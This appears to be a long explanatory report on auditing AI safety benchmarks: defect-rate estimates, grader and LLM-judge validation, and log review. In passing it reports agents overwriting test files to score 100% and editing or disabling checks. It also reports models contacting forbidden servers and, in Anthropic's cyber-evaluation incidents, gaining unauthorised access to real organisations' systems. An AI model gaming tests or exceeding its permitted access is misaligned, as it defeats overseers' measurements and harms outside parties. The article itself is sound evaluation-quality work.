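The best evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had independently written a set of fixes. Wang and colleagues divided the relevant fixes into 21 separate issues. The auditor found 14 of them, a recall of 66.7%, counting only findings with the same root cause as matches. Its precision was 58.3%, since 14 of its 24 findings on these tasks matched. Counting partial matches raises recall to 81.0% and precision to 70.8%.

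The precision figure is probably an underestimate, because the maintainers did not fix everything. The auditor also reported major issues in seven tasks that the maintainers had left unchanged. The researchers reviewed the 11 findings in these tasks by hand and fully agreed with eight. They also fully agreed with 73% of a separate sample of 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks. But the researchers worked on the auditor themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a fix by an outside maintainer.

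If the same error rates applied to the safety benchmarks, the true share of faulty tasks would be the flagged share multiplied by precision and divided by recall. The result varies considerably with the figures used.

| Assumed precision | Assumed recall | Implied share of safety tasks with a major issue |
|---|---|---|
| 58.3% | 100% | 24.6% |
| 73% | 100% | 30.8% |
| 58.3% | 66.7% | 36.9% |
| 73% | 66.7% | 46.2% |

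All of these rows call for caution. None of the 12 benchmarks in the hand-checked sample was a safety benchmark. The Terminal-Bench 2 figures count issues rather than tasks, and with only 24 findings, the 95% confidence interval for the 58.3% runs from about 37% to 78%. Those figures come from Claude Opus 4.6, which could read records of agents attempting the tasks, whereas the 42.2% comes from the newer Claude Opus 4.7, which saw only the task files. On eight benchmarks that the researchers audited both ways, access to the records led to major flags on 8.5% more tasks on average, so an audit of the files alone probably misses more problems.

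The safety benchmarks also vary widely. The auditor found major issues in 1 of 48 tasks in one benchmark and in 115 of 116 in another. Seven of the 22 benchmarks contributed about three-quarters of the flagged tasks, while in the median benchmark about 27% of tasks were flagged. One of the 22, BenchRisk, is a system for assessing other benchmarks and has no questions for AI models. The auditor still reported major issues in 26 of its 27 entries, which suggests that it sometimes applies its rubric to material that the rubric does not fit. The counts for individual benchmarks add up to 1,621 flagged tasks, but the summary gives 1,646.

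A developer therefore can't cite 42.2% as the defect rate of any particular safety test. But the figure is a good reason to check every item in a safety test before relying on it, because even the lowest defect rate in the table is far above what most thresholds can tolerate. By the earlier formula, a test meant to catch a model that passes 65% of the sound tasks could tolerate only 8.3% broken items.

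### How BenchGuard compares

BenchGuard, the system behind the ScienceAgentBench findings, is simpler. It puts the instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings in a single prompt and has a language model look for contradictions. Tu and colleagues ran it with five models from three companies.

They tested it on 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BIXBench benchmark. Experts had already reviewed these tasks and revised 17 of them, which gave the researchers 24 known issues. The best single model found 13 of the 24 (54.2%). Together, the five models found 20 (83.3%) for less than $15. Auto Benchmark Audit costs about $0.60 per task with one model, or roughly $30 for 50 tasks.

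When both systems used the same model on the same 24 issues, Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 and BenchGuard found 13. Each found 10 of 12 on ScienceAgentBench. These differences are too small to show that either design is better. Using several models appears to matter more, since different models find different issues.

Using several models also produces more to read. The five models made 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including many duplicates. Of the findings that did not match an expert revision, 272 needed sorting, which took the researchers less than an hour, or about 13 seconds each. They judged 24 to be probably real, and these described five distinct problems. That is quick enough for a first sort, but a hostile reader would want evidence that someone had examined the five problems properly.

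The experts and the models missed different defects. In one task, the reference solution removes two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models detected this, but the experts had not marked it. In another task, the models did not detect that the term "frequency ratio" was ambiguous. In a third, the experts added a requirement to give the answer as a decimal, which was arguably unnecessary because the grader already accepted percentages.

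BenchGuard's results on ScienceAgentBench are weaker evidence of how many defects it would find in other benchmarks. The 12 confirmed defects came from the researchers' own audit, so the list would omit any defect that every model overlooked.

### What automated filtering leaves behind

AI agents now write many tests as well as checking them. ATBench, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab and several universities, consists of 1,000 generated records of agents at work. The model under test reads each record and decides whether the agent behaved safely. If the record is unsafe, the model must also identify where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm resulted.

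To check these labels for *ATBench* (2026), Li, Luo and colleagues first used a program to reject records with malformed tool calls. A language model then checked that each record was plausible and matched its labels. Finally, five people reviewed all 1,000 records, with two people reviewing each record separately and a third resolving disagreements.

After the automated filter had run, the reviewers changed only 5 of the 1,000 verdicts of safe or unsafe (0.5%). The more detailed labels had a far higher error rate. The reviewers made 165 corrections to the labels of 129 records, which is 26% of the 497 records finally classed as unsafe. The accuracy of the simple verdicts would therefore have been a poor guide to the accuracy of the detailed labels.

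The human audit probably left some errors. All five reviewers were computer science graduate students from the team that built ATBench, and they checked existing labels rather than writing new ones. Li and colleagues later had three people label 50 unsafe records independently. Their labels for what the agent did wrong matched the audited ones only 67.3% of the time, whereas the audit had changed just 13.5% of those labels. Some categories have unclear boundaries, so a mismatch is not always an error, and a model that scores low on this label may have given reasonable answers.

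### Estimating how many defects remain

After repairing every defect that the automated checks found, an evaluator still needs to know how many defects remain. One way to estimate this is to have experts thoroughly check a random sample of the items that the checks did not flag.

Suppose they check 60 items and find no defects. If a share p of all the items were defective, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be (1 − p)^60. That chance falls to 5% when

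p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the defect rate were above about 5%, experts checking 60 items would find at least one defect at least 95% of the time. When a check of n items finds no defects, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is roughly 3/n, so 60 items give a limit of 5% and 300 give 1%. If the experts find one defect in the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

The limit holds only if the items are drawn at random. Checking the first 60 items in the file, or the 60 easiest to understand, gives no such limit, because defects often cluster by author or source. The calculation also assumes that the experts notice every defect they encounter. If they notice only two-thirds, the limit rises from 4.9% to about 7.3%.

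A small random sample can reveal widespread errors but may miss rare ones. In ATBench, a random sample of ten unsafe records would have included at least one wrong detailed label about 95% of the time. But a random sample of 60 records would have missed all five wrong verdicts of safe or unsafe about 74% of the time. Even when a sample shows that every record needs checking, someone still has to find and repair the individual errors.

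If two people review the whole test separately, the overlap between their lists gives another estimate. Biologists use the same method to count animals by catching, marking and recatching them. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 defects and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If that reviewer also found 75% of all the defects, the total is 30 / 0.75, or 40. The general formula is

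total ≈ (first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count) / number in common = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different defects, so about four remain.

The estimate assumes that reviewers work independently and that all defects are about equally easy to find. Real reviewers tend to notice the same obvious defects and miss the same subtle ones. Suppose a test has 60 defects, and each of two reviewers finds 90% of the 30 obvious ones and 20% of the 30 subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds 33 defects, and about 25.5 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 43. Together the reviewers have found 40 or 41, so they would believe that about two remain, when the actual number is about 20.

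The overlap is large because obvious defects fill both lists, and in the formula a large overlap implies thorough work. In the extreme case, a defect that neither reviewer could recognise has no effect on the estimate. For instance, two chemists from the same laboratory may both accept a procedure that another laboratory would reject.

A person and an AI agent miss different things, so pairing them should reduce this problem. On Terminal-Bench 2, the maintainers had fixed 21 issues and the AI auditor had at least 22 valid findings, with 14 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 33 defects, of which the maintainers and the auditor had together found 29. The true total is probably higher, because some of the auditor's other findings may also be valid and both are likely to have found the easier defects.

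Reviewers should each save their list before they talk to each other, because nobody can calculate the overlap once the lists are merged.

### Repairing, dropping or keeping a disputed item

When a reviewer or an auditor objects to an item, someone has to decide whether the objection is right. For example, Auto Benchmark Audit flagged a task for accepting only an unofficial copy of a software project as a source, although the instructions asked for official sources. Wang and colleagues report that their human reviewer disagreed with this finding. An item should stay as it is if the objection is wrong or if the item is merely hard. Models fail hard items as well as faulty ones, and a test of dangerous abilities needs some items that only a very capable model can pass.

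Repair is best when the item has a clear purpose and an obvious fix. One Terminal-Bench 2 task depended on a YouTube video that might disappear, so the maintainers put a copy of the video in the test. If only the reference answer was wrong, the evaluator can correct it and rescore the saved outputs. If the instructions or the environment change, the old outputs are answers to a different task, and every model has to attempt the new version. Someone who didn't make the repair should then solve the new version.

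Evaluators should drop items that cannot be repaired. One AIR-Bench prompt, written in invented slang, was so incoherent that the reviewer could not tell what a safe answer would be. A question that refers to a lost picture has the same problem. But if experts disagree about an item because two answers are defensible, accepting both is often better than dropping it.

Removing test items can bias the score when reviewers mainly check the ones that models fail. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 10 are impossible, and a model passes 54 of the 90 valid ones. Its raw score is 54%, and its correct score is 54 / 90, or 60%. Reviewers check the 46 failures and rightly remove the 10 impossible tasks, but they also remove 10 hard ones that they wrongly consider unclear. The score becomes 54 / 80, or 67.5%. The reviewers also miss any successes that the grader passed by mistake, because they checked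 only the failures.

Real scores move by similar amounts. The top system on Terminal-Bench 2, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scores 82.2% on the full set of tasks, 87.7% when tasks with major issues are removed, and 90.8% when tasks with minor issues are removed too. By definition, a competent developer can get past a minor issue, so the second increase probably comes partly from dropping tasks that were difficult but fair. Wang and colleagues checked whether the auditor was just flagging tasks that the agents had failed, and found that it also flagged quite a few that they had passed. The researchers acknowledge that someone could still inflate a score by choosing which flagged tasks to drop, and they published the evidence for each finding so that others can dispute it.

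In a test of good behaviour, the same bias makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests, a rate of 90%. Its developer argues that 10 of the 20 requests the model answered were badly written and drops them. The rate rises to 180 / 190, or almost 95%, even if the 180 refused requests were just as badly written.

To prevent this, the people who decide on disputed items should not know which models passed them, and they should examine a random sample of passed items as closely as the failed ones. As with any repair, the evaluator should also list the changes and report the score with and without them.

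Evaluators who use someone else's benchmark may have to keep that list themselves. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford group behind the screening method, told Stanford HAI that benchmark developers' reaction to the work had been "mixed". Most agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but they were often reluctant to commit to improving their benchmarks continually.

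## Testing the environment and the scoring code

A test with clear instructions and correct reference answers can still produce wrong scores if the software that runs or scores it is faulty. Programmers look for such faults by running a program on inputs for which they already know the right output, and evaluators can do the same with a task. They can submit a correct solution, nothing at all, correct solutions of an unexpected kind, and solutions with deliberate errors, and check that each gets the right score.

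*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two properties that a sound task needs. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. A missing file violates task validity, and a grader that accepts wrong answers violates outcome validity. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns both properties into specific checks.

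### Running a known correct solution

The evaluator first runs the reference solution in the environment and grades it as if a model had produced it. If the solution fails, either the task is impossible as set up or the grader rejects correct work, and every model will fail whatever its ability. This test would probably have exposed the misconfigured cyber task that AISI found no model could solve.

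The solution has to run under the same conditions as the model, with the same tools, permissions and time limit. If an engineer runs it with administrator rights, it may pass even though the task is impossible for the model.

A task that worked last year may also be broken now. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome browser section no longer worked because the sites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered the leading open-source agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points. Evaluators should rerun the known solutions shortly before each evaluation and use stored copies of websites where they can.

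The environment must also return to its starting state after each attempt, or one attempt may benefit from what another left behind. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. *LegoEnv* (2026), a system in which AI agents build test environments, admits an environment only if resetting it after the reference solution restores the exact starting state. In a similar check, *STAGE-Claw* (2026) has an agent rebuild each environment twice from scratch and compare the files, calendars, notes and email.

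### Submitting nothing

An agent that does nothing should score zero. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service test, it scored 38%.

Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. But the grader checked only that the agent had left the booking system unchanged, so it counted empty responses as successes. According to Zhu and colleagues, empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o did worse on the airline tasks, completing about 35%. An agent could gain another 2 points by printing the entire database, because for a few tasks the grader only searched the reply for specific text.

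The impossible tasks can be fixed by requiring the agent to tell the customer that the change is not allowed, so that an agent that does nothing fails. This is better than deleting them, because recognising an impossible request is a useful ability.

Tests of refusal have the same weakness. A model may return an empty answer to every request, for example because its connection has dropped. If the harness records those blanks as refusals, the model looks safer than it is. The evaluator can count empty outputs separately, or mix in harmless requests that the model has to answer.

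### Trying correct but unusual solutions

Running the reference solution shows only that one way of solving the task passes. For example, one Terminal-Bench 2 grader checked a single file path, so it would pass the reference solution but fail an equally good solution that used another path.

To find graders that reject correct solutions, an evaluator can write variants of the reference solution that give the answer as a fraction instead of a decimal, do the steps in a different order, or produce the same file with another program. The grader must pass every variant that the instructions allow. The evaluator can also test it on solutions from people who haven't seen the reference solution. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which graders' unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%.

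This defect matters especially in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a more capable model is more likely to find a route the test's developers did not foresee. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the grader recognise every end state a successful agent could reach. For a simulated attack on a website, that means every outcome that counts as a successful attack. If it is impossible to list them all, the evaluator can narrow the task instead, for example by naming the required file path in the instructions.

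### Planting faults

A grader loosened to accept unusual solutions may also accept wrong ones. Evaluators can check for this by introducing one error into a correct solution and seeing whether the grader rejects it. Software engineers call this *mutation testing*, and the share of faulty versions that the tests reject is the *mutation score*.

*LegoEnv* tests the grader for every task. Its builder removes one step at a time from the reference solution, and each check for required work must fail after at least one removal, because a check that never fails can't detect missing work. The grader also checks for things the agent must leave alone, and the builder must show that each of those checks can fail too.

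*LoLBench* (2026) describes a larger exercise, using tasks in which an agent implements a long design proposal in a big software system. The researchers altered one section of a proposal, then had a language model change the reference solution to match. This gave them 1,688 complete programs that each violated one part of the original proposal but still passed the tests of the system's existing behaviour. The original tests for the new behaviour caught 61% of these programs, and an enlarged set caught 96%. The 96% figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same faulty programs to find gaps in the tests and to measure the improvement.

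Some planted changes, such as a reworded comment, are harmless. When one passes the tests, an evaluator may mistake this for a gap in the tests and tighten them until they reject correct programs. To avoid this, *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses a language model to compare each change that passes the tests against the correct solution and judge whether it alters the program's behaviour.

Whether a planted change is a fault can also depend on what the task measures. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives the example of a task to write a log-archiving program in C, using several named techniques. The grader checks that a program with the right name is running and that its output files and totals are correct, so a program in another language would pass. That is acceptable if the task measures log processing, but not if it measures C programming.

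Weak graders can distort public rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, were wrong because the tests accepted incorrect fixes. KernelBench's tests varied the numbers fed to each program but not their arrangement in memory, so they overestimated how often the programs were correct by about 31 percentage points.

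Evaluators should check that the grader catches attempts to tamper with it as well as wrong answers, by planting examples of both. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with ones that always pass. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without doing any of the jobs.

### What the checklist found

Zhu and colleagues based their checklist on 17 widely used benchmarks for agents, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience. When they applied it to ten of the benchmarks, they found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in how results were reported in all ten. They found that such faults can cause relative errors of up to 100%, as when a score that should be 20% comes out as 40%.

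They also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. This reduced its overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Most of the reduction came from fixing one grader that looked for a certain command in the database's log without checking that the database had executed it. An agent could therefore pass by including the command anywhere in its request.

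Agents revealed the other fault by succeeding at one type of attack in every trial run. They were supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact it themselves, and the grader counted either as a success. Preventing this lowered success rates by 10%. Perfect scores in trial runs therefore need checking as much as scores of zero do.

Cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement to CVE-Bench, and the individual faults are easy to verify. The case is weaker evidence for the checklist, because the people who applied it had also written it, and nobody measured how many of the faults a careful team would have found without it.

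### Validating an LLM judge

A program that compares two strings can be tested with a few examples, but an LLM judge makes errors that depend on the wording of each output. The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rate by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts.

Suppose a judge flags harmful outputs. People label a sample of outputs without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. If θ is the true share of harmful outputs, the judge flags

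flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the harmful outputs it catches, and the second is the harmless ones it flags by mistake. Solving for θ gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

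A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If it flags 12% of a model's outputs overall, the true rate of harmful outputs is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. In 10,000 outputs, about 824 would be harmful, and the judge would flag 741 of them. It would also flag 459 of the 9,176 harmless outputs, so 38% of its 1,200 flags would be wrong.

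This judge's raw count is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. If the judge flags only 4% of outputs, the formula gives a negative number. This can happen by chance or because the specificity measured on the sample does not apply to these outputs.

The usual confidence interval for the raw score also understates the uncertainty. If the judge graded 2,000 outputs, the 95% interval around 12% runs from 10.6% to 13.4%, which excludes the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues give an interval that also allows for error in the measured sensitivity and specificity. If people labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs, this interval runs from about 2% to 12%.

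A developer with a limit of 10% could not tell from this whether the model exceeded it. More outputs would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few outputs of each kind first, then labelling more of whichever kind narrows the interval most. Here that is the harmless outputs, which are far more common. With 180 harmless and 20 harmful outputs labelled, the interval would shrink to about 4% to 13%.

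LLM judges err in both directions. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting AI models that process speech, people and an LLM judge labelled the same 500 outputs. The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe outputs but also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. With that specificity of 86%, it would flag about 14% of a perfectly safe model's outputs. Its false negative rate was 3 in 186, or 1.6%, but the paper reports 3 in 500 because it divides by all outputs instead of only the unsafe ones. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of the judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, one of them by as much as twenty to one.

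A sample of human labels covers only the kinds of error that occur in it, so planted faults are useful for testing judges too. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) describes a test built from 134 correct programs. The researchers put a single defect in a program, such as replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than", and made a matching edit that did not change how the program worked. A good judge lowers its score only for the defect. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) used planted faults to test judges of software diagrams and found that a judge may do well against human labels and badly on planted faults, or the reverse.

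### When a judge is less accurate on one model

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs once and reuse them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of harmful outputs changes, as long as these error rates stay the same. But the error rates can differ between models.

Suppose the evaluator tested the judge on model A's outputs. Model B phrases its harmful outputs more politely, so the judge flags only 60% of them.

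| | Flagged | Actual sensitivity | Actual specificity | Rate corrected with model A's figures | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Model B | 10% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 5.9% | 9.1% |

Model B appears safer but is more harmful, and the correction makes the apparent gap slightly wider than in the raw counts.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same judge accuracy figures for both models put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The correction made the error about 2.2 times as large for the first judge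 and 1.6 times as large for the second.

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For the two judges, this denominator was 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's. The low values on Gemma's answers were a warning sign, because dividing by such a small number magnifies any mistake in the other figures.

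Measuring the judge separately on each model removes the false assumption but doubles the labelling, and it did not fix the biology comparison. For one judge, the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Another method relies mainly on the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them. It got the direction right but put Gemma about 14 points ahead. Fiedler concludes that evaluators with a judge this poor should weaken their claim rather than look for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

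A judge's accuracy can differ between the models it scores because those models fail in different ways. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. A model that mostly gives dangerous financial advice could therefore look safer than one that writes violent text. The style of an output may also affect accuracy. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports safety judges' error rates separately for outputs in different styles and for outputs altered to mislead the judge.

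### Faults in the checks themselves

The code that checks a benchmark can be as faulty as the benchmark. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe what went wrong when they tried to audit five safety benchmarks with two small open models. They edited the questions and checked how the scores changed. Rewording a question should leave the score almost unchanged, while reversing its meaning should usually change it.

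They group the failures into five kinds, all of them invisible in the final numbers:

- **Edits that never reached the model.** On two benchmarks, one type of edit changed a setting that the scoring program did not read. The model saw the original prompt every time, so its answers looked perfectly stable. An earlier check had reported almost no such failures, because it examined a different file from the one that did the scoring.
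- **Answers that the software could not read.** A pattern matcher extracted an answer from only 44% of one model's responses and marked the other 56% wrong. Rewording a question changed how many responses it could read, so the audit was partly measuring the pattern matcher.
- **Scoring that departed from the benchmark's own method.** One model scored 99% on CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias. It looked extremely fair, but the software was counting the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice.
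- **Broken pairing in the statistics.** The code drew random samples of original and edited questions separately, although each edited question belongs with its original. This distorted the estimate of uncertainty.
- **One measure applied to tests with opposite aims.** On BBQ, another bias test, a fair model should give the same answer when the people in a question change. The audit's measure rewarded change, so a score of zero could mean a broken benchmark or a fair model.

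The researchers introduced one of the scoring faults themselves while repairing the edits that never reached the model. Their new code compared the probabilities a model assigned to "toxic" and "non-toxic", but it received probabilities for only the 50 most likely words. On most questions neither word was among them, so the code defaulted to the more common label, and the measured effect of rewording fell to exactly zero. They found the fault only when they inspected the underlying probabilities. Anyone who repairs a grader should therefore rerun all the earlier tests and add one that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

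Running scripted models through the evaluations could have caught some of these faults with little effort. A script that always picks the stereotyped sentence should get the worst possible score on CrowS-Pairs, but the fault would have given it the best. A script that always picks the first option would have exposed a separate fault, which was that the software listed the correct answers to TruthfulQA first.

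Li and colleagues propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks were still proposals. They also recommend publishing a history of every fault, including what a reader would have seen before the repair and how much the repair changed the result.

The study covers only 200 questions per benchmark, with one prompt template and one random seed, and the researchers were examining their own code. Their evidence for the pairing fault comes from a third model outside the main study and includes no direct comparison before and after the repair. The paper shows that these faults occur in practice, but not how common they are, and the researchers draw no conclusion about whether the five benchmarks are valid.

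A check also fails if someone wrongly dismisses the fault it finds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an overhaul of the company's training environments, which can break in the same ways as tests. The overhaul flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long.

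### How Inspect Evals handles review and versions

Most evaluators reuse some existing tests. Inspect Evals is a large public collection of evaluations for Inspect, a software framework that AISI developed with Meridian Labs. AISI set up the collection with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and volunteers contribute much of the code.

Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* requires anyone who changes an evaluation to write tests for any non-trivial code, then run the evaluation from start to finish on a few items and read the transcripts where relevant. A language model reviews each change before the maintainers do. Contributors may use AI to write code, but a person has to review and test it before submission. They should also give the task a new version number if the change could affect its results or the way other software calls it. This lets readers see when two scores come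 from different versions and so may not be comparable.

Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for AI agents that work on the collection, requires an agent reviewing an evaluation to go through every item on the quality checklist and record whatever it is unsure about in a separate file, so a person knows where to look first. It also gives instructions for automatically searching the logs for outside failures, formatting errors, refusals and cheating.

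*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the first eight months of maintaining such a repository. The maintainers ran leading models on part of each new evaluation and investigated any score that differed from the published one by more than 5%. Differences were fairly common, often because the original researchers had not published settings such as the exact model version. Sometimes the original code was faulty, so a mismatch does not show which implementation is wrong.

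A match is not conclusive either, since contributors often tested only 10–20% of the items to save money. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%, the contributor runs 100 questions, and results within five percentage points count as a match. A perfect copy would fail about 27% of the time by chance, while a copy with a bug that lowers accuracy by three points would pass about two-thirds of the time. Abbas and colleagues also found that people had to repeat the manual tests whenever the code changed, and they wanted to automate more of this work.

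Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations in May 2026. Developers now keep the code in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists the evaluations in a register. The maintainers still offer their old quality checklist for self-review but do not enforce it. Anyone who picks an evaluation from the register should therefore ask its developers which tests they ran.

Checking an old result also requires the original evidence, not just working code. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct a published claim for each of 124 evaluations in the collection, using the preserved evidence. They succeeded for only 14. The other 110 lacked necessary evidence, such as the original outputs or the judge's decisions. Rerunning an evaluation would produce new data, which could support a new claim but not confirm the old one.

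Evaluators also have to record the scoring rule, because it can change how models rank. AgentDojo measures how often attackers can hijack an AI agent. Qin and Tong applied two documented ways of counting to the same results. Attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o mini under the first, but 32.0% and 19.7% under the second, which the researchers considered more disputable. Claude 3.5 was the most resistant under both.

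### Keeping the tested model inside the environment

Environments for testing hacking also have to confine the model to the systems it has permission to attack. In 2026, several failed to do this.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured, and neither Anthropic nor the partner knew. OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models had reached the internet during tests by the same partner, for the same reason.

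In a separate case, AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The models were told which systems they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

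The partner's environment did not meet its specification, and a check before the runs could have revealed the open connection. AISI's environment had internet access as intended, so the same check would have found nothing wrong. It lacked a clear requirement about how the models could use that access.

The written requirements for an environment should therefore include containment, with its own test. Reading a sample of transcripts is a poor substitute for that test. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, and a random sample of 1,000 would have missed all six about 96% of the time. Testing the connection directly takes moments and does not depend on what the model does. Anthropic now asks outside partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated. It also acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

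The company also asks partners to confirm that each task is solvable, which is another reason to run a known correct solution. In two of its three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and looked elsewhere. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts about the environment. If a stated fact is false, the model may mistake real systems for part of the simulation.

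Anthropic has added a monitor that can block an action, end the run and alert a person. Evaluators can test such a monitor as they would test a grader, by planting a harmless violation and confirming that the run stops.

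## Checking runs and logs before accepting a score

Sound questions and well-tested code can still produce a meaningless score if something goes wrong during the run. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) repeatedly gave the model Qwen3-8B the same 1,319 school mathematics questions, with the same prompts and scoring. The model scored 0.08% in a run with an output limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% in a run with a limit of 1,024. Nothing else differed between the two runs. With only 8 tokens, the model was cut off before it reached an answer.

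Anyone who opened a few of those logs would have noticed the problem, so evaluators should look through the logs before they accept a score and decide what to do about each attempt that went wrong. They can *rerun* it after fixing the fault, *exclude* it from the score, *rescore* the saved output, or *disclose* the problem alongside the score.

How to handle a flawed run depends mainly on whether the model had a fair chance at the task. If it did and only the grade is wrong, rescoring is enough. If it did not, the evaluator should rerun the attempt. Excluding flawed runs is risky because problems often occur on the longest and hardest tasks, and removing those makes the test easier. Disclosure alone is a last resort for problems that nobody can fix, but evaluators should also disclose any repair that changes the score.

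| Problem | What appears in the log | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings | Settings that differ from the plan, "command not found" errors, missing reasoning | Fix and rerun |
| Degraded copy of the model | Often nothing unusual in any single log | Change the provider or set-up and rerun |
| Truncated output | The attempt stops at the token limit without an answer | Raise the limit and rerun |
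| Refusal | Apologies, requests for help, or no further use of tools | Rerun without safeguards or with another prompt, or disclose |
| Answer found online | A search or download, then a sudden correct answer | Rescore as a failure, or block the source and rerun |
| Other cheating | Edited tests, disabled checks, a crashed server | Rescore as a failure, or close the loophole and rerun |
| Recognition of the test | Words such as "test" or "scenario" in the reasoning, or nothing at all | Remove any obvious cue and rerun, and disclose |

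### Wrong settings and truncated outputs

A settings file records what the evaluator asked for, which may differ from what happened. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. Every model with a reasoning mode had reasoning set to "high", but two of them hardly used it.

Evaluators should also examine tool-use errors. Kirgis and colleagues report that these account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. A "command not found" message usually means that the evaluator should install missing software and rerun the attempt. If the model mistyped the command, the failure should count against the model.

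Truncation is harder to recognise when the score is believable. With a limit of 256 tokens, Verma's model scored 51.6%, a plausible score for a weaker model, but 59% of its answers had reached the limit. With 512 tokens, only 3% did, and the score was 92.0%. Excluding the truncated answers would have skewed the sample towards easier questions, since harder ones tend to need longer answers. It is better to raise the limit until few answers reach it and the score stops rising. Agents may never reach that point (Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens), so the evaluator has to report the limit as part of the result.

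Models that reason before they answer can use up their whole token limit on reasoning. When Verma switched reasoning on and set a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B never began its final answers, and its accuracy was 8.4%. Logs should therefore record the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately.

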